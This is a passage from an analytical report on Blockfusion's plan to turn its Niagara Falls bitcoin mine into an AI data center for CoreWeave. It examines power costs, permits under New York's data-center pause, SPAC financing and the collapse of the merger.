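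Blockfusion could therefore deliver 25 MW with its existing power and land, but the other 60 MW of the guaranteed block depends on a grid upgrade and probably a land purchase.

### Where the electricity comes from and what it costs

Blockfusion told investors that its power costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour ($60 per megawatt-hour) "all-in", which normally means the price includes delivery and fees as well as energy. National Grid runs the power lines, but a large customer in New York can buy its energy from another company. The Energy Mag's account of the investor materials doesn't include a supplier, contract length or price guarantee. The most likely place to find them is the merger registration statement, which Blockfusion and its planned listed successor first filed in December 2025 and amended in February and May 2026.

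Those terms matter more for an AI landlord than for a miner. New York's real-time wholesale price averaged $141 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and $114 in February, according to NYSRC, before falling to about $30 to $40 in early April. A miner can lower its average cost by switching off in the expensive hours, but CoreWeave's chips would keep running. If Blockfusion or CoreWeave had to buy power for 85 MW of computers at January's average, the month would cost about $5 million more than at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, before delivery charges. The true difference might be smaller, because power is usually cheaper around Niagara Falls than in the state as a whole, and most buyers fix prices at least a day ahead.

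NYISO divides the state into 11 pricing zones, from A in the west to K on Long Island. Zone A includes Buffalo and Niagara Falls. Its largest power station is the state-owned Niagara Power Project, a hydroelectric plant of about 2,600 MW a few miles from the site. Upstate New York generates roughly nine-tenths of its electricity without fossil fuels, mainly from hydro and nuclear plants. Congested transmission lines limit how much of this power can reach New York City, which helps keep upstate prices low.

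Blockfusion has described its power as clean and renewable, and in the June press release as "low-carbon". This is a fair description of the region's power, but a claim about what the company buys needs a contract to support it, such as an agreement with a wind farm, a purchase of renewable energy certificates, or an allocation of hydropower from the state. Neither the June release nor The Energy Mag's report mentions one. In its notice of the Bit Digital deal in 2021, Winston & Strawn wrote only that the energy was "anticipated" to come largely from zero-carbon sources.

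Blockfusion's site is near the Niagara hydropower plant, but being nearby does not give it any of the plant's output. By contrast, tenants of an industrial park in Genesee County, about 40 miles away, are to receive hydropower from the plant, according to National Grid's *Transmission Line to Support Genesee County Growth*.

New demand also has a different effect from existing demand, because gas plants usually supply it. The Niagara plant already uses the water available to it, and nuclear plants already run almost constantly, so neither can produce much more. The extra gas generation could be in Zone A or further east, where less hydropower would arrive because the data center was using more of it. If the 85 MW phase used 100 MW on average and gas supplied all of it, the extra emissions would be about 350,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. New wind or solar farms built for the site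 would reduce that.

Blockfusion has also announced a partnership that might put microreactors (very small nuclear reactors) on the site, according to Data Center Map. The reactors are unlikely to help with the first tranches, since each would need its own license and funding.

### Why miners convert

Mining earns very little at late 2026 prices. CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) shows bitcoin at $60,581 on 1 December. The calculation below assumes efficient machines and a worldwide total of 1,000 exahashes (a billion trillion guesses) a second, which is close to the level at the start of the year:

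- Bitcoin's rules create about 450 new coins a day, worth about $27.3 million to all miners together.
- One megawatt of efficient machines makes about 57,000 trillion guesses a second, or 0.0057% of the world total.
- That share is worth about $1,560 a day, or $570,000 a year.
- Running the machines all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $526,000.

Only about $44,000 per megawatt is left for wages, repairs and machines. A miner with older machines would lose money. Switching off when electricity is expensive helps a little. It also helps a little when competitors quit, because fewer miners then share the same number of coins.

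Blockfusion's June estimate of $2.2 million per critical megawatt comes to about $1.5 million per megawatt drawn from the grid, more than two and a half times the mining revenue. Older AI leases also pay more than mining. On a 2025 earnings call, Bitfarms, another miner moving into AI, put the rate in Core Scientific's 2024 deal with CoreWeave at about $120 per kilowatt a month, or about $1 million a year per megawatt drawn from the grid. Bitcoin would have to rise well above $100,000, with no new miners joining, for mining to match even that rate.

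The comparison makes leasing look better than it is, because an AI building costs many times more than a mining shed. But a miner that barely covers its power bill gives up almost no profit by converting. It also trades income that changes daily for rent that a lender can plan around, as long as the tenant stays solvent.

A tenant can save time by leasing a mining site because it may already have power, while a developer starting from an empty field in New York has to join the same queue as the other 12,000 MW. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that the project behind Hut 8's December lease will use about 200 MW of already energized capacity. Hut 8 aims to finish it in the second quarter of 2027, within seven months of the announcement, though it has not managed an AI build-out in-house before.

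This advantage is smaller at Niagara Falls than Blockfusion's description of an "energized" campus suggests. The existing connection covers about two-fifths of the guaranteed 85 MW and about a tenth of the 300 MW. CoreWeave would have to wait for grid power for the rest, much as it would at a new site.

### How earlier conversions have gone

Core Scientific successfully turned a crypto mine in Marble, North Carolina, into an AI data center and had handed all 65 MW to CoreWeave by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026), an entry in a database that draws on satellite images and company disclosures. The handover was completed about two years after the companies' first large deal. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $2.5 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. Most of that must be chips, since Blockfusion expects to spend only about $10.5 million per megawatt on its buildings.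 If a landlord finishes late, the tenant may therefore have idle equipment worth several times as much as the building.

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had fallen behind schedule at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, another former mining site. Bad weather and design changes had delayed the work. Core Scientific had far more experience than Blockfusion and had been working with CoreWeave for more than a year.

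Applied Digital did better at Ellendale partly because it had started early. It was already constructing a 100 MW AI building when it signed its leases with CoreWeave in June 2025, and it handed over the first space there before the end of the year. Blockfusion has not announced a partly built AI hall at Niagara Falls, and it probably would have if it had one, because it spent 2026 looking for investors.

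Blockfusion could still deliver 25 MW in 2027 if it finds money quickly, has already ordered the equipment that faces long delays, and uses prefabricated modules. This first tranche is small and the site already has power for it, so the work is easier than what Core Scientific attempted in Denton. But Blockfusion has never built an AI data center, and the merger that was to fund the start of construction ended with only 13 months left to meet the schedule. Delivery of the first tranche in 2028 seems more likely. The remaining 60 MW could take considerably longer because Blockfusion does not control when National Grid can supply the power.

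## Permission from the city and the state

Blockfusion appears to have the city's permission to run a bitcoin mine at Niagara Falls, but it is unclear whether this covers an AI data center. New York State also paused some environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more in July 2026, and the pause is still in effect. It probably doesn't affect the first 25 MW, as long as Blockfusion keeps the whole site below 50 MW, but it probably does affect the full 85 MW. A stricter bill on its way to the governor could cover even the first 25 MW.

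### The approvals an AI data center needs

| Approval | Who grants it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning for high energy use | City Council, with advice from the Planning Board | Reportedly granted in 2025 for the bitcoin mine |
| Environmental review | City Council | Begun for the mine; the AI plan may need more |
| Site plan and building permits | Planning Board and city inspectors | None known for AI halls |
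| Larger grid connection | National Grid, after a NYISO study | 500 MW request in the queue |
| Air, water and stormwater permits | State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) | None known; some paused |
| Tax relief | Usually the county's industrial development agency | No request known |

Press reports are the main source for the 2025 approvals. The council's resolutions would show exactly what it allowed, and the merger registration statement should describe any permits Blockfusion holds.

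### How the city came to regulate miners

Niagara Falls began regulating crypto mines because residents complained about the constant noise of their fans. Most of the complaints in local coverage were about mines other than Blockfusion's. *Council to consider bitcoin mine*, from the local news site Niagara Express, traces the city's zoning ordinance to a mine on Buffalo Avenue. Nobody mentioned noise from Blockfusion's site at a 2022 meeting about the proposed rules that WKBW, a Buffalo television station, covered. Mackinzie Dae, Blockfusion's director of operations, said that the company had the proper permits and that the proposal had "zero effect on us".

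The ordinance took effect on 1 October 2022, the day after a city moratorium on mining ended, and soon closed the mine. Bit Digital, Blockfusion's main customer, received a cease-and-desist notice within four days of the moratorium's end, according to CoinDesk (2022). The Block's *Bitcoin mining facility ordered to shut down*, which draws on Bit Digital's securities filing, reports that the notice barred mining "or related operations" until Blockfusion complied with the ordinance and other city codes. Niagara Falls required a mine that was already operating to meet the new rules, although cities often exempt existing businesses when zoning changes.

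Bit Digital expected the new permits to take "several months", as quoted in *City of Niagara Falls orders Blockfusion facility to cease and desist*, but they took well over two years. In July 2023, the council split over noise and the application stalled. In April 2024, the City of Niagara Falls' *Notice of Availability of Draft Scope* invited the public to inspect a draft list of the subjects that Blockfusion's environmental impact statement would cover. In February 2025, Blockfusion asked the council to accept a draft of the statement. Acceptance would open a 31-day comment period and send the application to the Planning Board for a hearing. According to The Energy Mag, local reports later that year said Blockfusion had won approvals tied to reopening the mine.

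The process was slow for an existing building in a heavy-industrial district that had drawn few known complaints. Blockfusion may have caused some of the delay, since it had to prepare the environmental documents. The council also had no experience with the ordinance in 2022, so a second application might go faster.

### Whether the mining approval covers AI

The city's 2024 notice describes a "data center and digital asset mining facility" with computers "designed to generate digital assets", which CoreWeave's computers would not do. If the council approved any data center within certain limits, Blockfusion may need only a new site plan and building permits. If it approved a bitcoin mine specifically, Blockfusion would have to ask the council to amend the approval.

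Switching from mining to AI probably does not exempt the site from the city's high-energy rules. In Niagara Express' *Niagara Falls Redevelopment presses on data center*, Niagara Falls Redevelopment, which is planning a different data center near the casino, says it asked the city to loosen the rules on location and noise. The company would have had little reason to ask if the rules applied only to miners.

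Blockfusion's AI plan is also much larger than the mine. The city's notice covers 5380 Frontier Avenue, so the neighboring land Blockfusion plans to buy probably needs its own rezoning. The 85 MW block would need more than twice the mine's power and about 40 diesel generators. The state's environmental review law lets the council require a supplemental impact statement when a project changes in ways the first statement did not examine. The first draft statement came ten months after the draft scope. A supplement should be narrower, but if it also took ten months and started now, the draft would be ready in about October 2027.

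The ordinance limits noise to 65 decibels at the edge of residential property, according to The Energy Mag. That is about as loud as a conversation, but it is a demanding limit for machinery that runs constantly. Liquid cooling could make the site quieter in normal operation because it replaces thousands of small, fast fans with a smaller number of large ones outdoors.

The generators are a bigger problem. Forty identical generators running together are about 16 decibels louder than one. If each produces 75 decibels at 7 meters, which requires a good soundproof enclosure, all 40 would exceed 65 decibels out to about 140 meters, assuming they stand close together on open ground. Walls and distance would reduce the noise, as would testing the generators one at a time, but a long power cut would require running most of them at once. An exemption for emergencies would therefore matter a great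 deal, but it is unclear whether the ordinance has one.

### Local support and objections

The city has given the project only mild support in public. According to ServerNews, the mayor's office said that technology investment should ultimately bring real benefits to local people, which sounds more like a condition than an endorsement. Mayor Robert Restaino was friendlier to the industry in 2022, even while proposing to restrict it. He told WKBW that the city needed to diversify its economy and that the companies' investment in their properties was "certainly appreciated".

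No job or tax figures for the site have been found. Most of a data center's jobs are in construction, and it may need only dozens of permanent staff afterward, so property tax is probably the stronger economic argument for the project. Blockfusion expected to spend about $900 million on the first 85 MW, which could add a lot to a small city's tax base. But New York does not tax movable equipment as property, so CoreWeave's chips, which could cost more than the building, would add nothing. An industrial development agency could also reduce the tax on the building for years in exchange for the investment.

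The best evidence of local opposition comes from the other data center, Niagara Falls Redevelopment's Niagara Digital Campus. In June 2026, more than two dozen people spoke at a council meeting about a legal settlement that would let the project go ahead, and most of them vehemently opposed the settlement, according to CNHI's *Niagara Falls City Council approves NFR settlement over loud objections*. Construction union representatives supported it for the jobs, and opponents shouted down people who spoke in favor. The council approved it. The settlement also covered the mayor's plan for an arena and park, so some of the anger was not about data centers.

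A residents' petition, *Oppose the proposed data center in Niagara Falls*, raises electricity bills, noise and drinking water. It does not name Blockfusion and relies on experience elsewhere, including reports from Morgan County, Georgia. The same objections could apply on Frontier Avenue, with different force:

- **Electricity bills.** If Blockfusion used 100 MW, it would add about 0.3% to New York's peak demand, so one data center should have little effect on statewide prices. The 12,000 MW of large projects in the state's queue could have a large effect. Households could also pay more if the utility spreads the cost of new lines across all its customers.

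- **Water.** Cooling towers that removed all the heat from 85 MW of computers by evaporation would use about 800,000 gallons a day, as much as some 2,700 homes. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, would use almost none, but they need more electricity and can be louder. Blockfusion has not said which it would use.

- **Noise.** This is the objection with the best local evidence, since noise from other mines led to the ordinance and noise concerns stalled Blockfusion's own permit in 2023.

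Blockfusion has an easier case than Niagara Falls Redevelopment because its site is industrial and already has a large power user. But council members who have just faced an angry crowd over one data center may ask more of the next applicant.

### The state's pause on permits

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, two weeks after Blockfusion announced its letter of intent. Under the order, DEC must withhold new discretionary permits (those it can refuse on the merits) for data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more. The law firm Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) explains that applications DEC had already accepted as complete can continue. North East Data probably had no such application, since the AI project had no announced tenant until two weeks before the order.

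*New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), another law firm's alert, quotes the order as applying to "construction or expansion", so Blockfusion cannot rely on already having a site. Dividing the campus into smaller buildings would not avoid the threshold either, because the order treats facilities on adjoining land as one data center. The order exempts data centers that support manufacturing, research, education or medical care. CoreWeave might argue that training AI models is research, but an exemption that broad would cover much of the industry the governor meant to pause.

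The table applies the order and the stricter bill to the power estimates for each stage:

| Stage | Gross capacity needed | Executive order: 50 MW or more | Bill: 20 MW or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tranche | 36 to 38 MW | Under, if the whole site stays below 50 MW | Over |
| Guaranteed 85 MW | 121 to 128 MW | Over | Over |
| Full campus | 429 to 451 MW | Over | Over |

The existing site is just under the order's threshold if Blockfusion's figure of 46 MW is right, but over it if The Energy Mag's figure of 50 MW is. Even if Blockfusion limited the site to 49 MW for now, DEC might consider the whole plan. It would be hard to present the first tranche as a small, separate data center when North East Data has asked for a 500 MW grid connection.

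The pause matters only if Blockfusion needs a discretionary DEC permit, and it probably does because of the generators. DEC often exempts individual emergency generators from air permits, but it can count their combined potential emissions. If each 3 MW generator runs for 500 hours a year, a common regulatory assumption, and emits 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, about the federal limit for standard emergency engines, 40 generators would emit about 420 tons a year. The roughly 12 needed for the first tranche would emit about 127 tons. The threshold for a major source in upstate New York is 100 tons. Cleaner engines or a strict limit on hours would reduce emissions, though DEC might have to approve the limit.

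The order does not stop the city from rezoning land or National Grid from connecting the site. Blockfusion can also renovate the inside of its building without DEC approval where the work needs only city permits. It could make some progress during the pause, but a lender would be reluctant to finance 85 MW of halls whose backup power lacks permits.

The length of the pause is uncertain. DEC has to wait until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a general study of the environmental effects of data centers. The governor's press release gave a limit of one year, but Phillips Lytle found no deadline for the study in the order. If the pause ends in July 2027, Blockfusion would still need time to get a permit. CoreWeave signed the lease two months after the order, so it presumably expected the first tranche to avoid the pause or made sure it could leave the lease if the permits did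 not come.

### The stricter bill

The legislature had already passed its own version, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with peak demand of 20 MW or more. The first tranche's computers alone would draw more than that. Blockfusion could argue that a converted cryptocurrency mine is not a "new" data center. That argument might work for the existing building, but it would be much weaker for new halls on newly bought land.

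Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported on 2 December that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul. If she signed it this month and the one-year moratorium ran from her signature, it would last until December 2027. Blockfusion could then miss its 2027 target for the first tranche even if it found the money. The moratorium would affect the other 60 MW less, since that capacity probably has to wait for a larger grid connection anyway.

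In May Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium", but by October she had made her pause central to her reelection campaign, according to Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. She cited 30 pending applications as one reason for the change. She could veto the bill, arguing that her order already does enough, or sign it in return for amendments, as New York governors often do. The bill passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both votes just exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though New York's legislature very rarely overrides one.

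The bill would also affect Blockfusion after the moratorium. It requires environmental impact assessments, labor protections and separate rate classes for electricity and water, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A separate rate class would let regulators charge data centers for more of the costs they impose on the grid. If they did, the rate of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour that Blockfusion advertised might rise.

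### Electricity rules and the 2022 mining law

New York's utility regulators are still working out how to connect large new electricity users and who should pay. Hochul's order told the Department of Public Service to form a working group on connections and apply a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which the developers who need a grid upgrade pay for it. The department must also consider a grid improvement fund that data center developers would pay for. In June, federal regulators ordered NYISO and the state's transmission owners to justify how they handle large new loads. Any new rules would very likely apply to North East Data's pending request.

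In September, Hochul added transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). These would probably apply to Blockfusion, but reporting rules should be a much smaller burden than a delayed permit.

The state's 2022 crypto mining law should not affect the project, even though the site is a former coal plant. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the law, it imposed a two-year pause on air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that house mining. The Niagara Falls mine draws its power from the grid, and the pause ended in November 2024.

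## How the construction was to be paid for

Blockfusion planned to raise about $208 million through its merger with Blue Acquisition Corp., less than a quarter of the roughly $900 million it expected to spend on the first 85 MW. It probably meant to borrow most of the rest against the CoreWeave lease. When the merger ended, Blockfusion lost the expected $208 million, and borrowing became harder because banks rarely lend to a project whose owner has put in little money.

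### How a SPAC raises money for a private company

A SPAC merger moves cash from public investors to a private company. Blue Acquisition Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for January to March, sets out the steps:

1. Blue raised the cash. On 16 June 2025, it sold 20.125 million units at $10 each and placed $201.25 million in a trust account. Each unit contained one share and a right to a tenth of another share if a merger closed.
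2. Blue chose a target, which had to be worth at least 80% of the money in the trust, and signed a merger agreement with Blockfusion.
3. The companies registered the new shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so that Blue could ask its shareholders to vote on the merger.
4. Around the time of the vote, each public shareholder could choose redemption, which means taking back a share of the trust in cash. At the end of March 2026, that was worth $10.31 per share.
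5. At closing, the combined company would receive whatever was left in the trust, provided that the two sides had met the other conditions. One was a minimum amount of cash, which the June 2026 press release mentioned without giving a figure.

Blue cannot spend the trust before it completes a merger, and if it has not completed one by 16 March 2027, it must return the trust to its public shareholders. At the end of March it had $358,534 in cash outside the trust and $1.6 million in short-term liabilities, so it could not have paid for any construction without a merger.

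The deal valued Blockfusion at $450 million, which its owners were to receive as about 45 million new shares, counted at $10 each. Managers would have kept control through shares with 20 votes each. The share exchange would not have brought in any cash, so the money for construction had to come from Blue's trust and from new investors.

The merger price depended almost entirely on plans. Blockfusion's management forecast net revenue of only $3 million for 2026 and no positive EBITDA until 2028, according to the script filed for the merger's investor call (Blue Acquisition Corp., 2025). Alberto Pontonio, an adviser to Blue, told investors that they would be paying just 3.6 times the EBITDA expected in 2030, based on a value of $480 million for the whole business, including debt. That multiple leaves out the $900 million that Blockfusion would have to spend before it could earn that profit.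 Including it raises the multiple to about 10, still well below the 20 or more that Pontonio cited for companies with signed AI leases, but those companies did not have to wait until 2030 for their earnings.

### Why shareholders might take their cash back

Blue's public shareholders had a good reason to redeem even if they thought $450 million was a fair price. Blue's sponsor, the group that set it up, had paid $25,000 for 7.1 million founder shares. The rights and some smaller holdings would have added 2.8 million more. These 9.9 million shares would have diluted everyone else's without adding any new cash to the merger.

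The effect is easiest to see by asking what Blockfusion had to be worth for a share to match the $10.31 from redemption:

- Blockfusion's owners, the sponsor and the other holders would have 45 million + 9.9 million = 54.9 million shares.
- At $10.31 each, those shares would be worth about $566 million.
- The combined company would also owe the underwriters of Blue's share sale a deferred fee of about $7 million.
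- Blockfusion therefore had to be worth about $573 million, or 27% more than the merger price.

This assumes the sponsor kept all its shares and ignores legal costs, which would raise the figure. The result does not depend on how many other shareholders redeem, because each takes out exactly the cash behind their own share. Anyone who stayed in was betting that Blockfusion was worth far more than Blue had agreed to pay. The September lease made that bet more reasonable, but shareholders could also redeem, keep their rights and buy the new shares later if the price fell.

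### The June package

Blockfusion and Blue had aimed to raise $200 million when they announced the merger. About half was to come from the trust, assuming that holders of 50% of the public shares would keep their shares. Part of the rest was to come from a private sale of stock to large investors at $10 a share.

By June 2026, the plan relied much more on debt. Blockfusion announced non-binding terms for $175 million of convertible notes, which are debt that holders may exchange for shares at a set price. Sona Asset Management, a credit investor, was to be the main buyer. Sona would also agree not to redeem about 3.3 million of Blue's public shares, or 16% of the total, which would keep about $33 million in the trust. If nobody had redeemed, the trust and the notes would have supplied about $380 million together. But Sona was to receive extra shares for not redeeming, which suggests that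 Blue did not expect many shareholders to keep their shares without an incentive.

The notes would have given investors some protection if the project went badly. Blockfusion said only that the conversion price would be at a premium to the merger valuation. As an illustration, at a conversion price of $12.50 per share, each $1,000 note could be exchanged for 80 shares. If the shares rose to $20, the holder could convert the note into shares worth $1,600. If they fell to $5, the holder could keep the note and demand $1,000 plus interest, as long as the company could pay.

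Blockfusion would have had to pay the interest in cash. At 8%, also an assumption, the interest would have been $14 million a year, several times the revenue Blockfusion expected for 2026. It would have needed to set aside part of the borrowed money to pay interest until CoreWeave began paying rent.

The investors would hand over the money only when the merger closed, and only if Blockfusion had met several other conditions:

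| Requirement for the notes | Position when the merger ended |
|---|---|
| A final contract with the investors | None known |
| A signed anchor lease | Met on 16 September, by Blockfusion's account |
| Agreements to buy land for expansion | None known |
| Completion of the merger | Failed |

When dpa-AFX reported the CoreWeave signing, Blockfusion had therefore met an important condition, but the lease alone was not enough to release the $175 million. The notes presumably also helped meet the merger's cash requirement. When deals depend on each other like this, companies usually close them all on the same day, which works well if every part is ready.

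### What $208 million would have built

The $208 million comes to about $2.4 million per MW over the guaranteed 85 MW. The Energy Mag reported that Blockfusion estimated the cost at about $10.5 million per MW, which leaves a gap of about $8 million per MW, or $692 million in total.

Without a loan, the $208 million package would not have covered even the first 25 MW, which would cost about $263 million at Blockfusion's estimate. The package would build a little under 20 MW if all of it went to construction. But the June release also assigned the money to working capital and merger costs, and Blockfusion would have needed to pay for the expansion land too.

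Blockfusion's cost estimate looks plausible for 2026. Industry averages are around $11 million per MW for a building without its chips, though liquid-cooled AI halls often cost more. Blockfusion can save a little by reusing its grid connection, but it also has to clear out a cryptocurrency mine and build on a small site. If costs were 20% higher than estimated, building the 85 MW would require another $180 million, almost as much as the whole June package.

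The estimate also seems to have stayed the same for some time. In November 2025, management told investors that it needed at least $900 million for the initial work and put the site's full potential at 106 MW. That was probably the gross capacity of the same project that Blockfusion described in June as 85 MW of critical IT capacity. The ratio between the two figures, 1.25, is reasonable for an efficient liquid-cooled site. If they do describe the same project, the guaranteed block would need somewhat less grid power than Galaxy's experience in Texas suggests, but still more than twice what the site has now. Blockfusion would also have kept the same construction budget for seven months while many other developers were competing for the same contractors and transformers.

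### Borrowing the rest against the lease

Landlords usually cover a funding gap of this size with a project loan to the subsidiary that owns the site, in this case North East Data. If the project fails, the bank can seize the building and the rent but generally has no claim on the parent company's other assets. The bank therefore studies the lease closely to see, among other things, whether the tenant can cancel it and what happens if the building is finished late.

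The landlord normally has to spend its own money first. The bank then releases the loan in stages, as an independent engineer confirms that the contractor has finished each part of the work. Once the tenant is paying rent, the landlord can often replace the construction loan with a longer, cheaper one, because there is no longer a risk that the building will be late or unfinished.

A rough calculation shows how much the rent could support. Management forecast about $100 million of EBITDA in 2029, the first full year of billing for 85 MW. Suppose that a bank wanted that profit to be 1.25 times the yearly loan payments, leaving $80 million for the payments, and wanted full repayment over the 15-year lease:

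| Interest rate | Loan that $80 million a year repays | Money needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $729 million | $171 million |
| 8% | $685 million | $215 million |
| 10% | $608 million | $292 million |

At 8% interest, the amount Blockfusion would need from other sources is close to the $208 million in the June package. The plan therefore looked reasonable, but it left almost no room for delays or higher costs. If Blockfusion drew the loan evenly over two years, interest during construction could add about $55 million. It is unclear whether the $900 million budget includes that interest.

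The $208 million package was also weaker than the same amount of ordinary share capital, because $175 million of it was notes. These were debt, even if Blockfusion passed the money down to North East Data as equity. Only the $33 million from Sona's shares was equity, less than 4% of the project's cost. Blockfusion would have needed cash from North East Data to pay interest on the notes, and project lenders often block such transfers when a project is late or short of money.

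How much a bank would lend also depends on who pays for electricity. Benzinga's *Blockfusion USA And Blue Acquisition Corp Has Entered Into A Definitive Business* (2025) gives a management forecast of $209 million in gross revenue for 2030, while the script for the investor call gives $160 million in net revenue. The $49 million difference is close to the cost of electricity for a 106 MW site, which would be about $56 million at full load and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Blockfusion was probably planning to pass the power bill on to its tenant, which would protect its rental income from a rise in electricity prices. The rent implied by the June figures is therefore somewhat more likely to exclude power.

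The difference in other costs is harder to explain. The gap between net revenue and EBITDA was about $30 million for 2030 in the November forecast and about $50 million for 2029 in the June forecast. The June forecast may be more realistic, or Blockfusion may have agreed to pay more of the running costs. A bank would want to know which, because an extra $20 million of profit a year would support about $137 million more borrowing at 8% on the terms above.

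Blockfusion could also start with just 25 MW. If that first stage earned its proportional share of the profit, a loan on the same terms would cover about $200 million of its $263 million cost, leaving Blockfusion to raise a little over $60 million. It would probably need more, since the first stage has to cover costs that later stages would share, such as engineering and head-office staff. But that would still be much easier to raise than $900 million, and the first stage does not have to wait for a larger grid connection.

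### How the merger ended

According to secwatch.observer, Blockfusion ended the merger under section 8.1(b) of the agreement, on the ground that the parties had not met or waived all the closing conditions by the 30 November deadline. The site's summary does not identify the conditions, but it lists the dates of the agreement's six amendments: 19 March, 6 May, 30 June, 31 July, 2 September and 21 September. At least some of the amendments probably moved the deadline, and they may also have changed the price or other terms.

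The companies could have amended the agreement a seventh time. Blue still had three and a half months before its own deadline, and its insiders had strong reasons to keep trying. Without a merger, the sponsor's founder shares would have no claim on the trust and the underwriters would not get their deferred fee. Blockfusion, not Blue, gave the notice. Either Blockfusion no longer wanted the deal, or both sides had concluded that more time would not help.

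A shortage of cash seems the most likely cause. Shareholders could have redeemed much of the trust, the notes are not known to have gone beyond a proposal, and a target company can usually withdraw if the SPAC brings less than the promised minimum. The land could also have been the problem, since the notes required purchase agreements.

A more favorable explanation is that the lease made Blockfusion's owners unwilling to sell at a price set ten months earlier. Pontonio had told investors that the market tends to value companies like Blockfusion more highly once they sign a major lease. But the owners could have asked for a higher price in the last amendment, which came after they signed the lease. If they had left for a better offer, they would have had good reason to announce it, and no replacement merger, share sale or construction loan was publicly known in the first days of December.

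No break-up fee has been disclosed, so Blockfusion may have left the merger without paying Blue anything. It probably still has to pay its own lawyers and accountants for a year of work on it, which could be a significant cost for a company expecting $3 million in revenue.

### Who filed and signed the notice

secwatch.observer lists Blockfusion USA, Inc. as the company that filed the 8-K, the form companies use to report major events to the SEC. Blue has to report the termination separately, within four business days. If it counts from 1 December, its filing is due by 7 December and may give a fuller explanation.

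Private companies do not normally file 8-Ks. Blockfusion most likely filed one because the SEC had cleared the merger's registration statement, which can require even an unlisted company to file public reports for a time. If so, the SEC's review did not stop the merger, and Blockfusion may have to publish an annual report for 2026, which would contain audited accounts and probably describe the CoreWeave lease. Until then, the registration statement is the best source for its past accounts, since the forecasts given to investors do not show its cash or debt.

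Emiliano Lo Manto signed the termination notice as chief executive of Blockfusion USA, and Robert Scott signed as chief financial officer. The June release had quoted Alex Martini as chief executive. Lo Manto is most likely Martini signing with a fuller legal name, so the company probably did not change its leadership just before the merger collapsed. The November 2025 script lists the chief executive as "Alex Martini - Lo Manto", and he opened by calling himself Alex Martini. Emiliano Lo Manto could also be a relative with the same surname.

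Scott was also already at Blockfusion. The Org's *Alex Martini*, an undated profile on a website of company organization charts, lists Scott as the company's general counsel. Scott may have moved to the finance job or taken it on as well. A lender might prefer a finance chief who has handled large construction loans, but a small company often gives one person several jobs.

Blockfusion may also have lost a useful director when the merger ended. Aber Whitcomb, a co-founder of Core Scientific, was to join the listed company's board after closing. Core Scientific has converted mines for CoreWeave, so his advice and contacts would have been valuable at Niagara Falls. He could still join the private company's board, but no such appointment is known.

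### Whether the lease can bring the money

It is partly true that a signed lease brings in the money for construction, and partly true that the money gets the data center built. The optimistic case for the project depends on both claims.

Blockfusion says it has a signed lease, but a bank would also need to see the undisclosed terms and check CoreWeave's credit. A lender can read the lease in private, so the lack of public detail does not prevent a loan, but it makes one hard for outsiders to predict.

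A good lease can bring in most of the money, but probably not the first part. On the estimates above, Blockfusion would need about $170 million to $290 million of its own money for all 85 MW. The merger was supposed to supply that, but it failed 76 days after the lease announcement. Blockfusion's experience is therefore evidence against the simple version of the argument. It does not show that the lease is worthless to investors, since the June notes were tied to a merger that had its own problems. Another investor could put money in without persuading thousands of public shareholders not to redeem.

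With funding and enough time, Blockfusion would probably deliver the first 25 MW. In November 2025, its founders estimated that they could deliver capacity 16 to 20 months after receiving funding, so funding on 1 January 2027 would mean delivery between May and September 2028. Even on the fastest estimate, they needed the money by the end of August 2026 to deliver anything in 2027, so the June schedule was already in trouble when CoreWeave signed. Blockfusion may have shortened the work by finishing its designs early. Management said it had hired the architects Gensler and the engineers JB&B and Thornton Tomasetti, and that "the only remaining step is capital".

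That was too optimistic for the other 60 MW. Blockfusion also needs a larger grid connection, state permits and probably more land, and it cannot simply buy the first two. A careful lender would want to see all three before financing the later tranches, which make up most of the guaranteed capacity.

### What the termination means for the lease

Ending the merger agreement did not by itself end the lease, and CoreWeave does not need a publicly listed landlord, but the termination could still affect the lease indirectly. A tenant might require a small landlord to prove it has funding, or to start construction, by a certain date, and might keep the right to leave if it does not. If the CoreWeave lease has such a clause, the loss of the merger makes Blockfusion more likely to breach it. CoreWeave might extend the deadline rather than lose the site, especially if it still needs space in 2028,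 but it could ask for a lower rent in return.

Blockfusion also has more freedom than it did in November, because merger agreements usually stop a target from negotiating with other buyers and this one has ended. Blockfusion could merge with another SPAC, sell part of North East Data to an infrastructure fund, or sell the whole site to a more experienced developer. It could also ask CoreWeave to pay some rent in advance or fund part of the construction.

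Bringing in a developer or an infrastructure fund seems more promising than another SPAC. A second SPAC merger could take most of a year and would face the same problem with redemptions, while a developer with its own cash could start work as soon as it had checked the lease and the site. Blockfusion's owners would probably have to give up control, and might get less than the $450 million Blue had offered in shares. CoreWeave might welcome the change, because its landlord would then have more money and a better record of finishing buildings.

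## How dependable CoreWeave is as a tenant

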